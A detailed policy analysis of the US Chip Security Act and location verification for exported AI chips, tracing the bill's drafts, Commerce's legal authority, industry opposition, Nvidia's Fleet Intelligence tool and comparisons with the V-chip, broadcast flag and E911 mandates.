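Commerce can set different requirements for different regions and companies. It might accept an attestation from an American cloud company that runs its own data center in Japan, but require location signals from a little-known buyer in a country that smugglers use. To accept an attestation from an American company, Commerce would have to find that the company kept continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. This flexibility would save low-risk buyers some money, but it would also let Commerce avoid requiring location signals at all.

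Rehman, a blogger who supports the bill's aim, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random. An operator that knows the date of an inspection could move incriminating equipment beforehand or bring in borrowed chips to replace missing ones. Inspectors could detect borrowed chips by checking each chip's identity, but the bill does not expressly require this. Rehman wants surprise inspections as well as scheduled ones.

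Two phrases in the committee's version limit what Commerce can demand. The mechanism must verify diversion "to the maximum extent practicable", and it must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. The second phrase appears to exclude techniques that engineers perfect after that day, even if they do so before the deadline. The D.C. Circuit read a similar limit into the television tuner law in 1980, but here Congress would write it into the statute. Chip makers could then cite it against any mechanism they considered untested.

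Whether the mandate is feasible depends partly on which mechanism Commerce picks. Inspectors could count chips now, but the feasibility of location signals is disputed. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could provide such signals.

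Any better mechanisms would come later. Commerce would have two years to study improvements and would then report each year for three more. The study would have to estimate what each method costs, how it affects a chip's performance, whether it adds security flaws and how much a smuggler would have to spend to defeat it on a large scale. The last estimate is especially useful because a method that can be defeated may still be worth having if defeating it costs more than the chips are worth. Commerce could require an improvement within two years of finishing the study, so a requirement might not take effect until four years after enactment.

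### How the bill changed after May 2025

The bill that Huizenga introduced in May 2025 was shorter and closer to the older device mandates. The Senate version defined a chip security mechanism only as a software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism, and did not list audits or attestations. It set a 180-day deadline for each chip to be "outfitted with" mechanisms that verified its location.

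A marked-up draft from two months later, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), changed "outfitted with" to "secured by" and added the list of mechanisms. Under the new wording, a company might be able to comply with a guard, a locked room or an annual inventory instead of building something into the chip.

The bill still required location verification at that point, as did the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8 Offered by Mr. Huizenga of Michigan* (2025), an August discussion draft that would have added the bill to that year's defense act. The committee's version of March 2026 replaces this with a check on whether someone has diverted the chip to a destination of concern. If a chip moved without permission from Malaysia to Thailand, it would be in the wrong place under the old wording, but under the new wording a mechanism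 would only need to show that the chip had not gone to China or another listed country.

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the mechanism | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What it must verify | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern | The same |
| Limits on the requirement | Feasible and appropriate techniques | The same, "to the maximum extent practicable" | Feasible and appropriate techniques, consistent with Commerce's own recommendations |
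| Reports of problems | Required from license holders that obtain credible information | Required when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is not diverted | Commerce may require them |
| Study of improvements | Due after one year | Due after two years | Due after two years |
| Adopting improvements | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

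Most of these changes gave industry more time or Commerce more freedom, but the March 2026 reporting rule was an exception. The original version, published by the House Select Committee on China, required a license holder to report only if it obtained "credible information" that a chip had moved, changed users or been tampered with, so a company that never checked might have had nothing to report. The March version required a report whenever the mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was safe, after a reasonable time for repairs. In the Kuala Lumpur example, the 800 unresponsive chips would have triggered a report even if nobody knew where they were. The June amendment kept this better test but made the reporting duty optional.

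Later drafts of the bill also dropped stronger forms of control. The original version required Commerce to study how to verify what work a chip was doing and how to change the functions of illegally acquired chips. By August 2025, the drafts omitted both subjects and stated that nothing in the bill directed Commerce to require a "kill switch", geofencing or location hardware. The June 2026 version still allows a software-based location signal but does not direct Commerce to require any that needs "physical changes to hardware". This protects chip makers from an expensive redesign, but it also means the first mechanisms would have to rely on security features already in the chips.

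The bill's June wording would permit a location verification system without requiring one, but politicians have continued to describe the bill in its earlier form. When the committee approved it, Representative John Moolenaar said that it advanced the president's AI plan "by implementing location verification". That plan, published in July 2025, asked the government to explore such features. Senator Elizabeth Warren said in December 2026 that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

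### From the committee to the defense bill

The June amendment added a requirement that, before the mandate, Commerce assess the possible mechanisms and recommend a set that was technically feasible, cost-effective and good for American technology leadership. Its rule would then have to be consistent with those recommendations. If Commerce recommended only audits and attestations, the law would not require it to go further.

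If the president had signed this version on December 20, 2026, Commerce's report to Congress would be due after 210 days, on July 18, 2027, and its proposed rule after 270 days, on September 16. The final rule would be due on December 20, 2027, the same day the mandate would take effect. Commerce would have about three months to consider public comments and finish the rule. Companies could receive the final requirements on the day they had to start meeting them, unless Commerce worked faster or phased them in. The FCC, by comparison, took more than two years after the V-chip law to adopt a technical rule, and then gave manufacturers over a year to build the first sets.

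The June version would also let Commerce waive any requirement if it found that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips outside the mandate. Commerce would have to send Congress a quantitative justification at least 30 days in advance. The July 2025 draft required only seven days' notice.

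Most bills of this kind never reach a vote in both chambers. Supporters therefore tried to add this one to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House passed its version in July 2026 by 216 votes to 214 (Kat Cammack's office, *Congresswoman Kat Cammack Secures Ten Amendments in House-Passed National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). The same month, Beijing protested a move to include three export-control measures in the bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

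The Chip Security Act is one of three chip measures proposed for the defense bill. Of the other two, the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled his support for the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them and that Scott's was the last approval needed.

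A House text of the defense bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8. Any chip provisions in it would still need votes in both chambers and the president's signature. Until then, Commerce has only its existing legal powers.

### What Commerce can already require

Those powers come mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It authorizes the president to control exports, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfers", in which an item stays in the same foreign country but its user or use changes. Commerce exercises most of this authority. It can require a license, refuse to grant one or attach conditions to it, and it can check after shipment that goods are where they should be. A company that willfully breaks the rules faces a criminal fine of up to $1 million, and individuals face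 up to 20 years in prison.

Commerce could therefore refuse to license a shipment of AI chips unless the exporter agreed to verify their location. It has already written such a condition. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, describes a Commerce program for trusted data center operators. Applicants had to show that they could verify that chips had not left the approved country, and Commerce expressly named delay-based location verification as one way to do so. The program was part of a wider rule on AI chips that Commerce issued in January 2025 and said in May that it would rescind. The government withdrew the rule for policy reasons, not because a court had found the condition unlawful.

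License conditions work only where an export needs a license. To reach chips bound for exempt countries, Commerce would first have to extend the license requirement to those countries. The January 2025 rule did so for almost the whole world, with exceptions for close allies. So the 2018 act probably lets Commerce create most of a location mandate on its own, but does not require it to. The Chip Security Act would require Commerce to create the mandate by a deadline.

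It would also give Commerce clearer power over companies that export nothing. Under the June version, Commerce could keep a record of the location and current user of each covered chip, and demand information for it from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security or distribution. Chip designers could then have to help even if another company had built the chips into servers and shipped them abroad. Factories that make chips to someone else's design would be exempt from the mechanism requirement. Drafters had trouble with the record provision, and in a bracketed note in the August 2025 draft they asked what record Commerce was supposed to keep.

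### Chips that stay in the United States

The 2018 act does not authorize a general location mandate for chips that Americans buy and use at home. A sale between two companies in Texas is neither an export nor an in-country transfer, a term the act uses only for transfers within a foreign country. A seller who knows that a buyer plans to smuggle the chips abroad can break the law by completing the sale, but that rule covers only taking part in an illegal export.

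The Chip Security Act would not change this. Its main requirement covers only chips that go to or move within foreign countries, and the June version adds that nothing in it directs Commerce to apply the rules to chips in the United States. This limit avoids a dispute over the government tracking Americans' computers, but a smuggler could still buy servers from an American dealer, claim they were for a domestic data center and send them to China. No one would have had to equip those chips with a security mechanism, because the dealer thought they were staying in the country.

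A manufacturer could close much of the gap by shipping the same location software in every chip. It might prefer to, since maintaining one version is simpler than maintaining two. But it would have to decide whether to leave the feature switched off for American customers. If it did, a smuggler would not turn it on.

### Duties that continue after the sale

The broadcast flag failed in court because it took effect only after a transmission was over. An opponent of location verification could similarly argue that the export of a chip to Malaysia is over once the chip arrives, so a power over exports does not cover a duty to report on the chip for years afterward.

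The argument is much weaker against Commerce because Congress gave it power over what happens to a chip after export. Sending a chip on from Malaysia to China is a reexport, and transferring it to another company within Malaysia is an in-country transfer. A location check helps detect these events, which the statute expressly covers, while nothing in the Communications Act covered the copying of a program after its broadcast. The exporter has also accepted the duty in return for a license, whereas television manufacturers did not need the FCC's permission for each sale.

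The comparison is more useful for cases at the edges of the mandate. Suppose Commerce relied only on the 2018 act and ordered a Malaysian data center to report on chips it had lawfully bought years earlier, with no conditions attached, and had never moved. The data center would not be exporting, reexporting or transferring anything. Commerce could argue that it needed the reports to catch transfers that other operators were hiding, but a court might ask where the statute put such a duty on someone who was only keeping a chip. The June version would largely resolve that question because it expressly authorizes verifying the location of any exported chip.

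### Renting a chip from abroad

A Chinese customer can use a chip that never leaves its approved data center by renting computing time over the internet, sending instructions to Malaysia and receiving the results. Because the chips have not moved, the landmark server in Singapore still gets its reply in 10 milliseconds and an inspector still finds all 8,000 in place.

The June version of the Chip Security Act barely addresses remote access. It tells Commerce to look for mechanisms that can show whether someone has illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, but the mandate that follows covers only diversion. Lawmakers addressed remote access in the AI Overwatch Act instead, with language that Senator Dave McCormick supported.

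The 2018 act also covers remote access less clearly than location checks. It defines an export mainly as sending an item out of the country, and a customer who rents a chip receives only the results of its work. Commerce's remote-access rule of November 2026 is therefore more vulnerable than a location condition to the argument that the agency has read the act too broadly. Commerce can reduce that risk by attaching terms about remote users to the license for the chip itself, since the chip does cross a border. It can also use a separate power in the act over Americans who support certain foreign weapons programs and military intelligence services, though that power would not reach most commercial customers.

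### How a court would read the statute today

Since the broadcast flag case, the Supreme Court has made it harder for agencies to defend broad readings of their powers. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), it overruled *Chevron*, the deference precedent that the FCC had invoked to defend the flag, so judges must now decide for themselves what an unclear law means. If Commerce claimed that "export" included renting a chip over the internet, a court would give that view only as much weight as its reasoning deserved.

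The decision still allows Congress to give an agency discretion explicitly. The Chip Security Act does so repeatedly, for example by letting Commerce vary the mechanisms as it "deems appropriate". A court would check that Commerce stayed within those words, but it would have no reason to choose between audits and location signals itself.

*Loper Bright* may also matter less here than in most areas of regulation. The Court based it on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law under which companies challenge federal rules. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's export functions from that law's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review, and the June version of the Chip Security Act would extend the exemption to the new mandate. The libraries that defeated the broadcast flag faced no such exemption. Under it, a chip maker could still argue that Commerce had violated the Constitution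 or acted entirely outside its powers, but courts seldom accept the second argument.

The exemption also disadvantages the public. The June version requires Commerce to publish a proposed rule and consult industry, academics and security experts, which the 2018 act does not. If Commerce consulted them badly, they might have no practical way to enforce the requirement in court.

The other change is the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress before it decides a matter of vast economic and political significance (*West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency*, 2022). The D.C. Circuit made a similar point in 2005 when it quoted the line about elephants in mouseholes. Chip makers could argue that a worldwide tracking system for one of the most valuable American exports is such a matter, and that a general power to license exports does not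 clearly authorize it.

Commerce would have a good answer, since conditions on exports are an ordinary use of an export control law. It could also point out that courts usually give the government more freedom in national security and foreign affairs. That point is less reassuring after *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), in which the Supreme Court held that a law on international emergencies did not authorize the president to impose tariffs. Some of the justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine.

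If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, the doctrine would pose little threat to audits, attestations or location signals, because the statute names all three. A kill switch requirement would be more open to challenge. The June version states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, but it doesn't prohibit Commerce from doing so, and it preserves the department's other enforcement powers. If a future administration tried to require kill switches under the 2018 act, chip makers could argue that Congress had considered the idea and declined to order it. Commerce would then be claiming a far-reaching power over devices without clear statutory authority, much as the FCC did with the broadcast flag.

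## Industry resistance: who pays, who gains and what ends the opposition

Companies usually fought hardest over issues other than the price of the added part. Television makers wanted more time to build in the V-chip, and broadcasters feared that ratings would drive away advertisers. The most bitter argument over the broadcast flag was about who would approve the protection technologies. Of the three mandates, only phone location needed equipment expensive enough to delay the rollout. A check built into AI chips also looks cheap, and chip makers worry more about losing the trust of foreign customers.

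### Costs and beneficiaries

| | V-chip | Broadcast flag | E911 phone location | Location checks on AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Television makers; broadcasters, if advertisers leave | Television makers; viewers who lose some lawful copying | Carriers and their customers; local governments | Chip makers and their foreign customers |
| Who gains | Parents | Studios, broadcasters, owners of approved technologies | Callers; sellers of location technology | The US government; exporters, if approvals get faster |
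| Cost per unit | No official figure; about $50 for a separate box | Very small, according to two manufacturers | Higher where fewer customers share the equipment | $25 to $125 a year for servers, on the assumptions below |
| Divisions in the industry | NBC and BET refused the added letters | Five electronics companies helped plan it; other manufacturers objected | Phone makers wanted delay; a positioning company came to oppose it | Trade associations oppose the bill; six companies support it |

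FCC officials expected a separate V-chip box to sell for about $50, according to Next TV's *FCC Approves V-Chip, TV Ratings*. The built-in version almost certainly cost far less, because a television already had a case, a power supply and a circuit that read line 21 for captions. Manufacturers could also spread the design cost over about 23 million sets a year.

For AI chips, Transformer reports cost estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group that has studied location verification. The software update might cost less than $1 million, and 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. Spread over only 100,000 chips, the servers would cost $25 to $125 per chip a year. Over a million chips, they would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip. The estimate leaves out the work of investigating chips that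 do not reply.

These sums are tiny compared with the price of a chip. *The Chip Security Act*, a Center for AI Safety Action Fund page advocating for the bill, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion to China in 2024, which works out to roughly $36,000 to $50,000 each. Even at the higher estimate of the check's cost, Nvidia would lose more revenue from one canceled order for a $36,000 chip than it would spend checking 280 chips for a year. Chip makers therefore have good reason to care more about how customers react than about what the check costs.

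Unlike the older industries, they could also lose sales. A television maker could expect to sell about as many sets with a V-chip as without one, but an effective location check would end sales to smugglers' front companies. The Action Fund quotes David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". The loss might be small while chips are scarce, since other buyers would take most of the chips that smugglers could no longer get.

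Being well organized did not guarantee that a mandate's beneficiaries would get it. The studios lost the broadcast flag despite having money, lobbyists and a detailed plan. Parents were less organized but got the V-chip because Congress had ordered it. Location checks on AI chips would mainly serve the government's own security policy, and most buyers of the chips would gain nothing from them directly.

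### Which objections proved right

Companies and their critics raised five kinds of objection to the older mandates.

| Objection | V-chip | Broadcast flag | E911 phone location |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cannot be done | Wrong: sets went on sale on schedule | Wrong about building it; probably right that copies would still reach the internet | Right for some rural areas and for the address database; wrong for most phones |
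| It costs too much | Little evidence | Wrong about the part itself | Partly right for small carriers |
| There is no time | Right about 1998; manufacturers then met the later dates | Untested | Right for many carriers |
| It harms users | Unproven for the circuit; the ratings remain in dispute | Right: the court found that it would probably stop a lawful use | Right about privacy, after carriers sold location data |
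| The agency lacks power | Wrong for the circuit; largely right for the ratings | Right | Did not stop the mandate; Congress endorsed the FCC's work |

Complaints about deadlines succeeded most often, and regulators gave up little by granting more time. "We listened to their concerns about timing," FCC Chairman William Kennard said when he gave television makers an extra year. But some of these complaints were bargaining positions. When some phone makers asked in 2000 for about two and a half more years, their competitors were ready to say that the technology worked.

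When companies said a mandate was impossible to meet, they were usually right only about certain places or dates. A carrier with three towers in a line could not locate a caller beside the highway, but that was a reason for an exception only in that county. Harm to users took longer to appear and was harder to predict.

The only objection that defeated a mandate was that the regulator lacked the legal power to impose it. That objection matters less for the Chip Security Act because Congress would grant the power. The industry has therefore tried to keep the bill from passing, with arguments about feasibility, time and harm.

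### The first objections to the chip bill

In May 2025, the month the bill appeared, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told reporters, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, quotes this as the company's position at the time. On that view, there was no reason to track the chips.

In July the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, joined TechNet and other groups in a letter to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. They called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of technical feasibility before any law is passed. They also pointed out that many data centers are "air-gapped", or not connected to outside networks, so their chips could not answer a remote server.

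Both points had some merit, and later drafts largely addressed them. Audits and attestations need no network connection, and Commerce would have to assess the methods before requiring any. Later drafts also extended the deadline from 180 days to a year. According to Transformer, major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years, though IAPS thought a software method might take as little as six months.

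The associations still opposed the bill. John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, rejected "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" in the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (March 3, 2026). That description fit the original bill better than the later drafts. Neuffer also warned that unproven security features could undermine "global trust" in American semiconductors.

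By September the industry had shifted from arguing about engineering to arguing about appearances. Groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, urged congressional leaders to keep the Senate version out of the defense bill. "Merely creating the impression" of deeper government control would be harmful, they wrote, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Drafters cannot easily answer that objection by extending a deadline or adding an exemption.

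A trade group's members may not all agree with its letter. Roll Call cites an Axios report that Anthropic, an AI developer, was a notable exception to the lobbying. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that six companies had told congressional leaders in June that the bill would bring "faster export approvals" and "greater access to new markets".

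### Backdoors, kill switches and the Clipper Chip

Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* in August 2025, after Chinese authorities questioned whether its chips were safe. The post argues that any built-in way to disable a chip remotely is a weakness hackers will eventually find. Nvidia's processors run medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as AI models, so a stolen shutdown command could do great damage. The post compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

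Its historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993. The chip scrambled users' communications, but the government could obtain copies of the keys needed to read them. Researchers found flaws in the design, and the government abandoned the program after a public backlash.

The comparison with Clipper is persuasive for kill switches and much weaker for location checks. Clipper depended on a store of secret keys, which a thief or a dishonest official could misuse. A landmark server can check a digital signature without knowing the chip's secret key, and the reply contains no information about the chip's work. A location check still adds software that answers outside messages, and any such software can contain mistakes. Supporters respond that data centers already use the same identity feature to check that nobody has tampered with their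 chips.

Supporters overstate their case too. The Action Fund says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes only says that the bill should not be read as requiring them. The Action Fund also says location data would stay with companies unless they had a problem to report. That fits the original bill, but the June 2026 version would let Commerce keep a record of every covered chip's location and user. Foreign customers would be right to expect more government involvement than the Action Fund describes.

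Both sides also praise software that the user controls. Nvidia accepts optional features such as "find my phone", and the Action Fund says that the chip's owner would control the location software. But the owner may be the smuggler, who would switch it off. User control is compatible with enforcement only if switching the software off has consequences, such as an inspection or the refusal of the next shipment. Those consequences would come through the export license, so the chip would not need a built-in penalty.

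### Foreign trust and Chinese competitors

The industry's economic argument is that buyers who distrust American chips will turn to Chinese ones, such as Huawei's. The United States would then lose both sales and the influence that comes from supplying the world's data centers. A buyer in Indonesia or Brazil may also object in principle to equipment that reports to a foreign government, however little it reports.

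There is some evidence for this fear. Chinese authorities challenged Nvidia over the bill's ideas before any law existed. Beijing also has reasons to discourage location checks, since they would make smuggling harder and let Chinese chip makers advertise chips without them. In 2025 Chinese AI chips were still far behind American ones in quality and quantity, according to Transformer, so most buyers outside China had no equal alternative. This protection for American chip makers will weaken if China's production grows as planned.

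Supporters answer that the alternative to checking chips is refusing sales, which drives buyers away even faster. In November 2026, for example, the Commerce Department's remote-access rule required a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Customers in Malaysia of the American reseller International Computer Concepts had already passed background checks and now face further review. The company's vice president of global sales, Richard Rudometkin, worried about "vilifying an entire region" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). But he said his company would gladly adopt Nvidia's location tool if that helped its customers get approval.

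One reseller's view is weak evidence about a worldwide market, but his reasoning suggests that buyers might accept a location check if it replaced months of waiting for a license. Without that benefit, the check is only a nuisance to them. The greater sales that supporters promise therefore depend on Commerce relaxing its rules for customers who accept checks, and the Chip Security Act does not require it to do so.

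### The GAIN AI Act

The industry had already defeated one chip measure in a defense bill, the GAIN AI Act of 2025. The act would have made the Commerce Department presume against granting an export license unless the seller certified that no American buyer wanted the chips, but it would not have required a built-in feature. Neuffer (2025) told congressional leaders that the requirements were "impossible to comply with as a practical matter" and would push customers toward foreign competitors.

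He had a point about the certificate, because no company can know what every possible buyer wants. He also wrote that the bill could have counted the normal time needed to make chips to order as a backlog. Six months later, the SIA opposed the Chip Security Act with similar claims about feasibility and foreign competition, though counting or locating chips is much easier than proving that nobody wants them.

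On December 3, 2025, Nvidia CEO Huang met separately with President Trump and with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, according to Fortune (2025). He told reporters that American companies should get "the best and the most and first" but opposed a law that would guarantee it. He was relieved at reports that lawmakers had dropped the GAIN AI Act from the defense bill, according to Webull's *Nvidia CEO Huang Blasts Proposed State AI Laws Moments After Trump Meeting*. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lobbying to kill the act in a statement published by the Senate Banking Committee. The effect of his meetings is hard to judge because the trade associations had been working against the measure for months.

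### What Nvidia said in private

In November 2026 Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed computer chips, gave MIT Technology Review a different account of Nvidia's views. He said that in technical discussions the company's staff had responded to the bill's requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation, according to Newsroom America.

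Other evidence supports Foster's recollection, which would be weak evidence alone because he wants the bill to pass. The Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". The Foundation for American Innovation says a small team of general software engineers used readily available software to build a working prototype on Nvidia's H100 chip in a few weeks. Independent experts told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips.

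The SIA's word "untested" could still be accurate. A prototype shows that a chip can respond to a landmark server, but not that a worldwide system would withstand smugglers who study it for years. But the associations wanted proof "at a global deployment scale" before any mandate, and the Action Fund fairly objects that no one can provide it without deploying the system. The FCC dealt with a similar problem in phone location by setting modest targets first and raising them later.

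### Fleet Intelligence becomes compulsory

Meanwhile, Nvidia had announced its own software in December 2025. Later called Fleet Intelligence, it lets data center operators monitor their chips' power use, temperature and physical location. Operators could choose whether to install it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the data could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling.

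On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would make its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data center chips, and Commerce uses its records in audits, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*. Nvidia also promised to keep inspecting customers' sites, created a chief compliance officer post and asked Congress to write Commerce's remote-access rules into law.

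The timing suggests that political pressure mattered more than any technical advance. News outlets had reported that Huang had an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US investigation over chip smuggling. US officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence, but he says he does not believe it. The board reportedly forced him to resign in November and reinstated him 11 days later. Nvidia announced the new policy the day before he was due to face Congress.

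The new requirement leaves large gaps. The tool covers 100,000 chips, fewer than smugglers took to China in 2024 alone, if the Action Fund's figure is right. The announcement concerned companies that rent out chips, so a front company that buys servers and says they are for its own use might never have to install the software.

### Huang's testimony

Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, a year after his private meeting with its Republican members. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). His statement contradicted his May 2025 position and removed the simplest argument against a mandate.

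Huang placed the problem outside Nvidia's direct control. The company sells chips to computer makers, which build them into systems for data centers and cloud providers. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he called this supply chain "very complicated". According to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*, he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's own customers did not send chips to China. When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang said that identifying the final users was a real problem because "they're not my customers". A Justice Department official told Newsweek that day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

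Huang's description of the supply chain is a reason to want a check that stays with the chip. A chip that answers a landmark server can still do so after three resales, when the original seller's paperwork no longer covers it. Huang told the senators that Nvidia had developed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", but that not all customers or countries would necessarily accept it.

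That admission is probably the best argument for a legal requirement, because the customers most likely to refuse an optional tool include those with something to hide. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, had asked in his opening statement whether American companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He signaled support for the chip measures the same day, so Nvidia's new policy had not persuaded him that a law was unnecessary.

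### Adopting the feature before the law requires it

The television industry's own ratings made the V-chip mandate workable, but they also left the industry in control of the labels.

Fleet Intelligence could have both effects. Nvidia can hardly call location checks untested while it requires customers to use them, and a government system could build on software that many data centers already run. Early adoption also gives Nvidia a reason to want a law, because as long as it acts alone, customers who dislike tracking can buy from AMD, an American competitor. A law covering both companies would remove that disadvantage, as the caption decoder law did for television makers, but it would not bind Huawei.

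The risk is that Commerce adopts Nvidia's tool as the standard. The June version of the bill favors cost-effective methods, and software that is free and already in use would be an obvious choice. Nvidia would then run the check on sales it profits from. Commerce could limit this conflict of interest by operating its own landmark servers or requiring Nvidia to report every chip that stopped replying. Unlike the FCC after 1998, Commerce would also keep the power to require a better method after its study of improvements.

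Foster wants to go further. He told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a bill in the new year requiring a license to operate advanced chips, with a check before a chip could connect. A chip without a valid license could not operate, so Nvidia's warnings about kill switches would apply much more directly to that proposal than to a location check.

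## Durability: what keeps a mandate working after it becomes law

A mandate can last in three senses. The rule can stay in force, the feature can stay in the devices people buy, and the feature can keep doing what lawmakers wanted.

| | Rule in force | Feature in devices | Feature does its job |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-chip | Yes, since 1998 | In every new television the rule covers | Only where parents set it, and for a shrinking share of viewing |
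| Broadcast flag | No; a court struck it down before the deadline | Never compulsory | Never tested |
| E911 phone location | Yes, with several revisions | In nearly all phones | Mostly, but poorly for floors and apartment numbers |

Only phone location has lasted in all three senses. The V-chip has lasted in the first two and largely failed in the third. The copy-control rule did not last, but the encryption in ATSC 3.0 now serves its aim by restricting copying without any order to manufacturers.

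Four conditions explain most of the difference in durability: a statute that survives in court, a standard that regulators can revise, a partner outside the device that keeps supporting the feature, and a user who wants the feature to work. AI chips could meet the first three, but the last is much harder to meet.

### A statute and the policy behind it

The Chip Security Act would give a location check the express authority that the broadcast flag lacked. But the check would serve a purpose only while the United States wants to control where its chips go. Nobody campaigned against locating emergency callers, whereas export policy has changed direction repeatedly in two years.

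The Biden administration issued its rule on AI chips, which included a location condition for trusted data centers, in January 2025. Four months later, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule. That summer it also reversed its own restriction on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. It later allowed case-by-case sales of the stronger H200. In November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, this time on remote access. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes that rule as the first policy response to the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

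Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told Transformer in 2025 that location verification made sense only if the government wanted to restrict China's access to chips. "That context may not exist for much longer," he said. Congress has since moved toward tighter restrictions, but the case for location verification still depends on them. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If that period began on December 20, 2026, and the Chip Security Act became law the same day, the ban could end in June 2028, six months after the location mandate took effect. Exporters would still need licenses, but a later administration could grant them freely.

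A statute is harder to undo than a rule, which an administration can withdraw on its own. But a statute would not stop a reluctant Commerce Department from choosing the weakest mechanism on the list or using its waiver.

### Revising a check after the sale

The FCC has been revising its phone location standards for almost 30 years. The V-chip standard was less flexible, because an analog television could read only the rating categories of 1997. AI chips are more adaptable, because their makers can change some functions after sale by updating the firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that a firmware update would be enough to add a location check, because the chips already contain the hardware to communicate. James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that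 Nvidia's processors also contain the necessary key.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool relies on signed reports that currently work only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin processors, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Researchers have built prototypes on the older H100, so the limit probably has more to do with Nvidia's software than with the chips.

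| Chips | Can a check be added? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips in lawful use | Yes, with existing software | Operators have to install it |
| Older chips in lawful use, such as the H100 | Probably, by firmware | Nvidia would have to support it |
| Chips that smugglers already hold | Not in practice | The holder has no reason to install an update |
| Future designs | Yes, with stronger protection in the hardware | Years of research and design |

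The Foundation for American Innovation concedes that software or firmware checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but says such hardware would need significant further research. The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act does not direct Commerce to require tamper-proof hardware.

Estimates of how many chips an update can't reach vary widely. CSIS reports that more than a million deliberately weakened Nvidia chips have reached China through gray markets since October 2022. That is far above the estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024, partly because it covers a longer period and may count different models. Fleet Intelligence covers 100,000 chips, but nobody can calculate what share that is because Nvidia has not said how many of its chips are in use worldwide.

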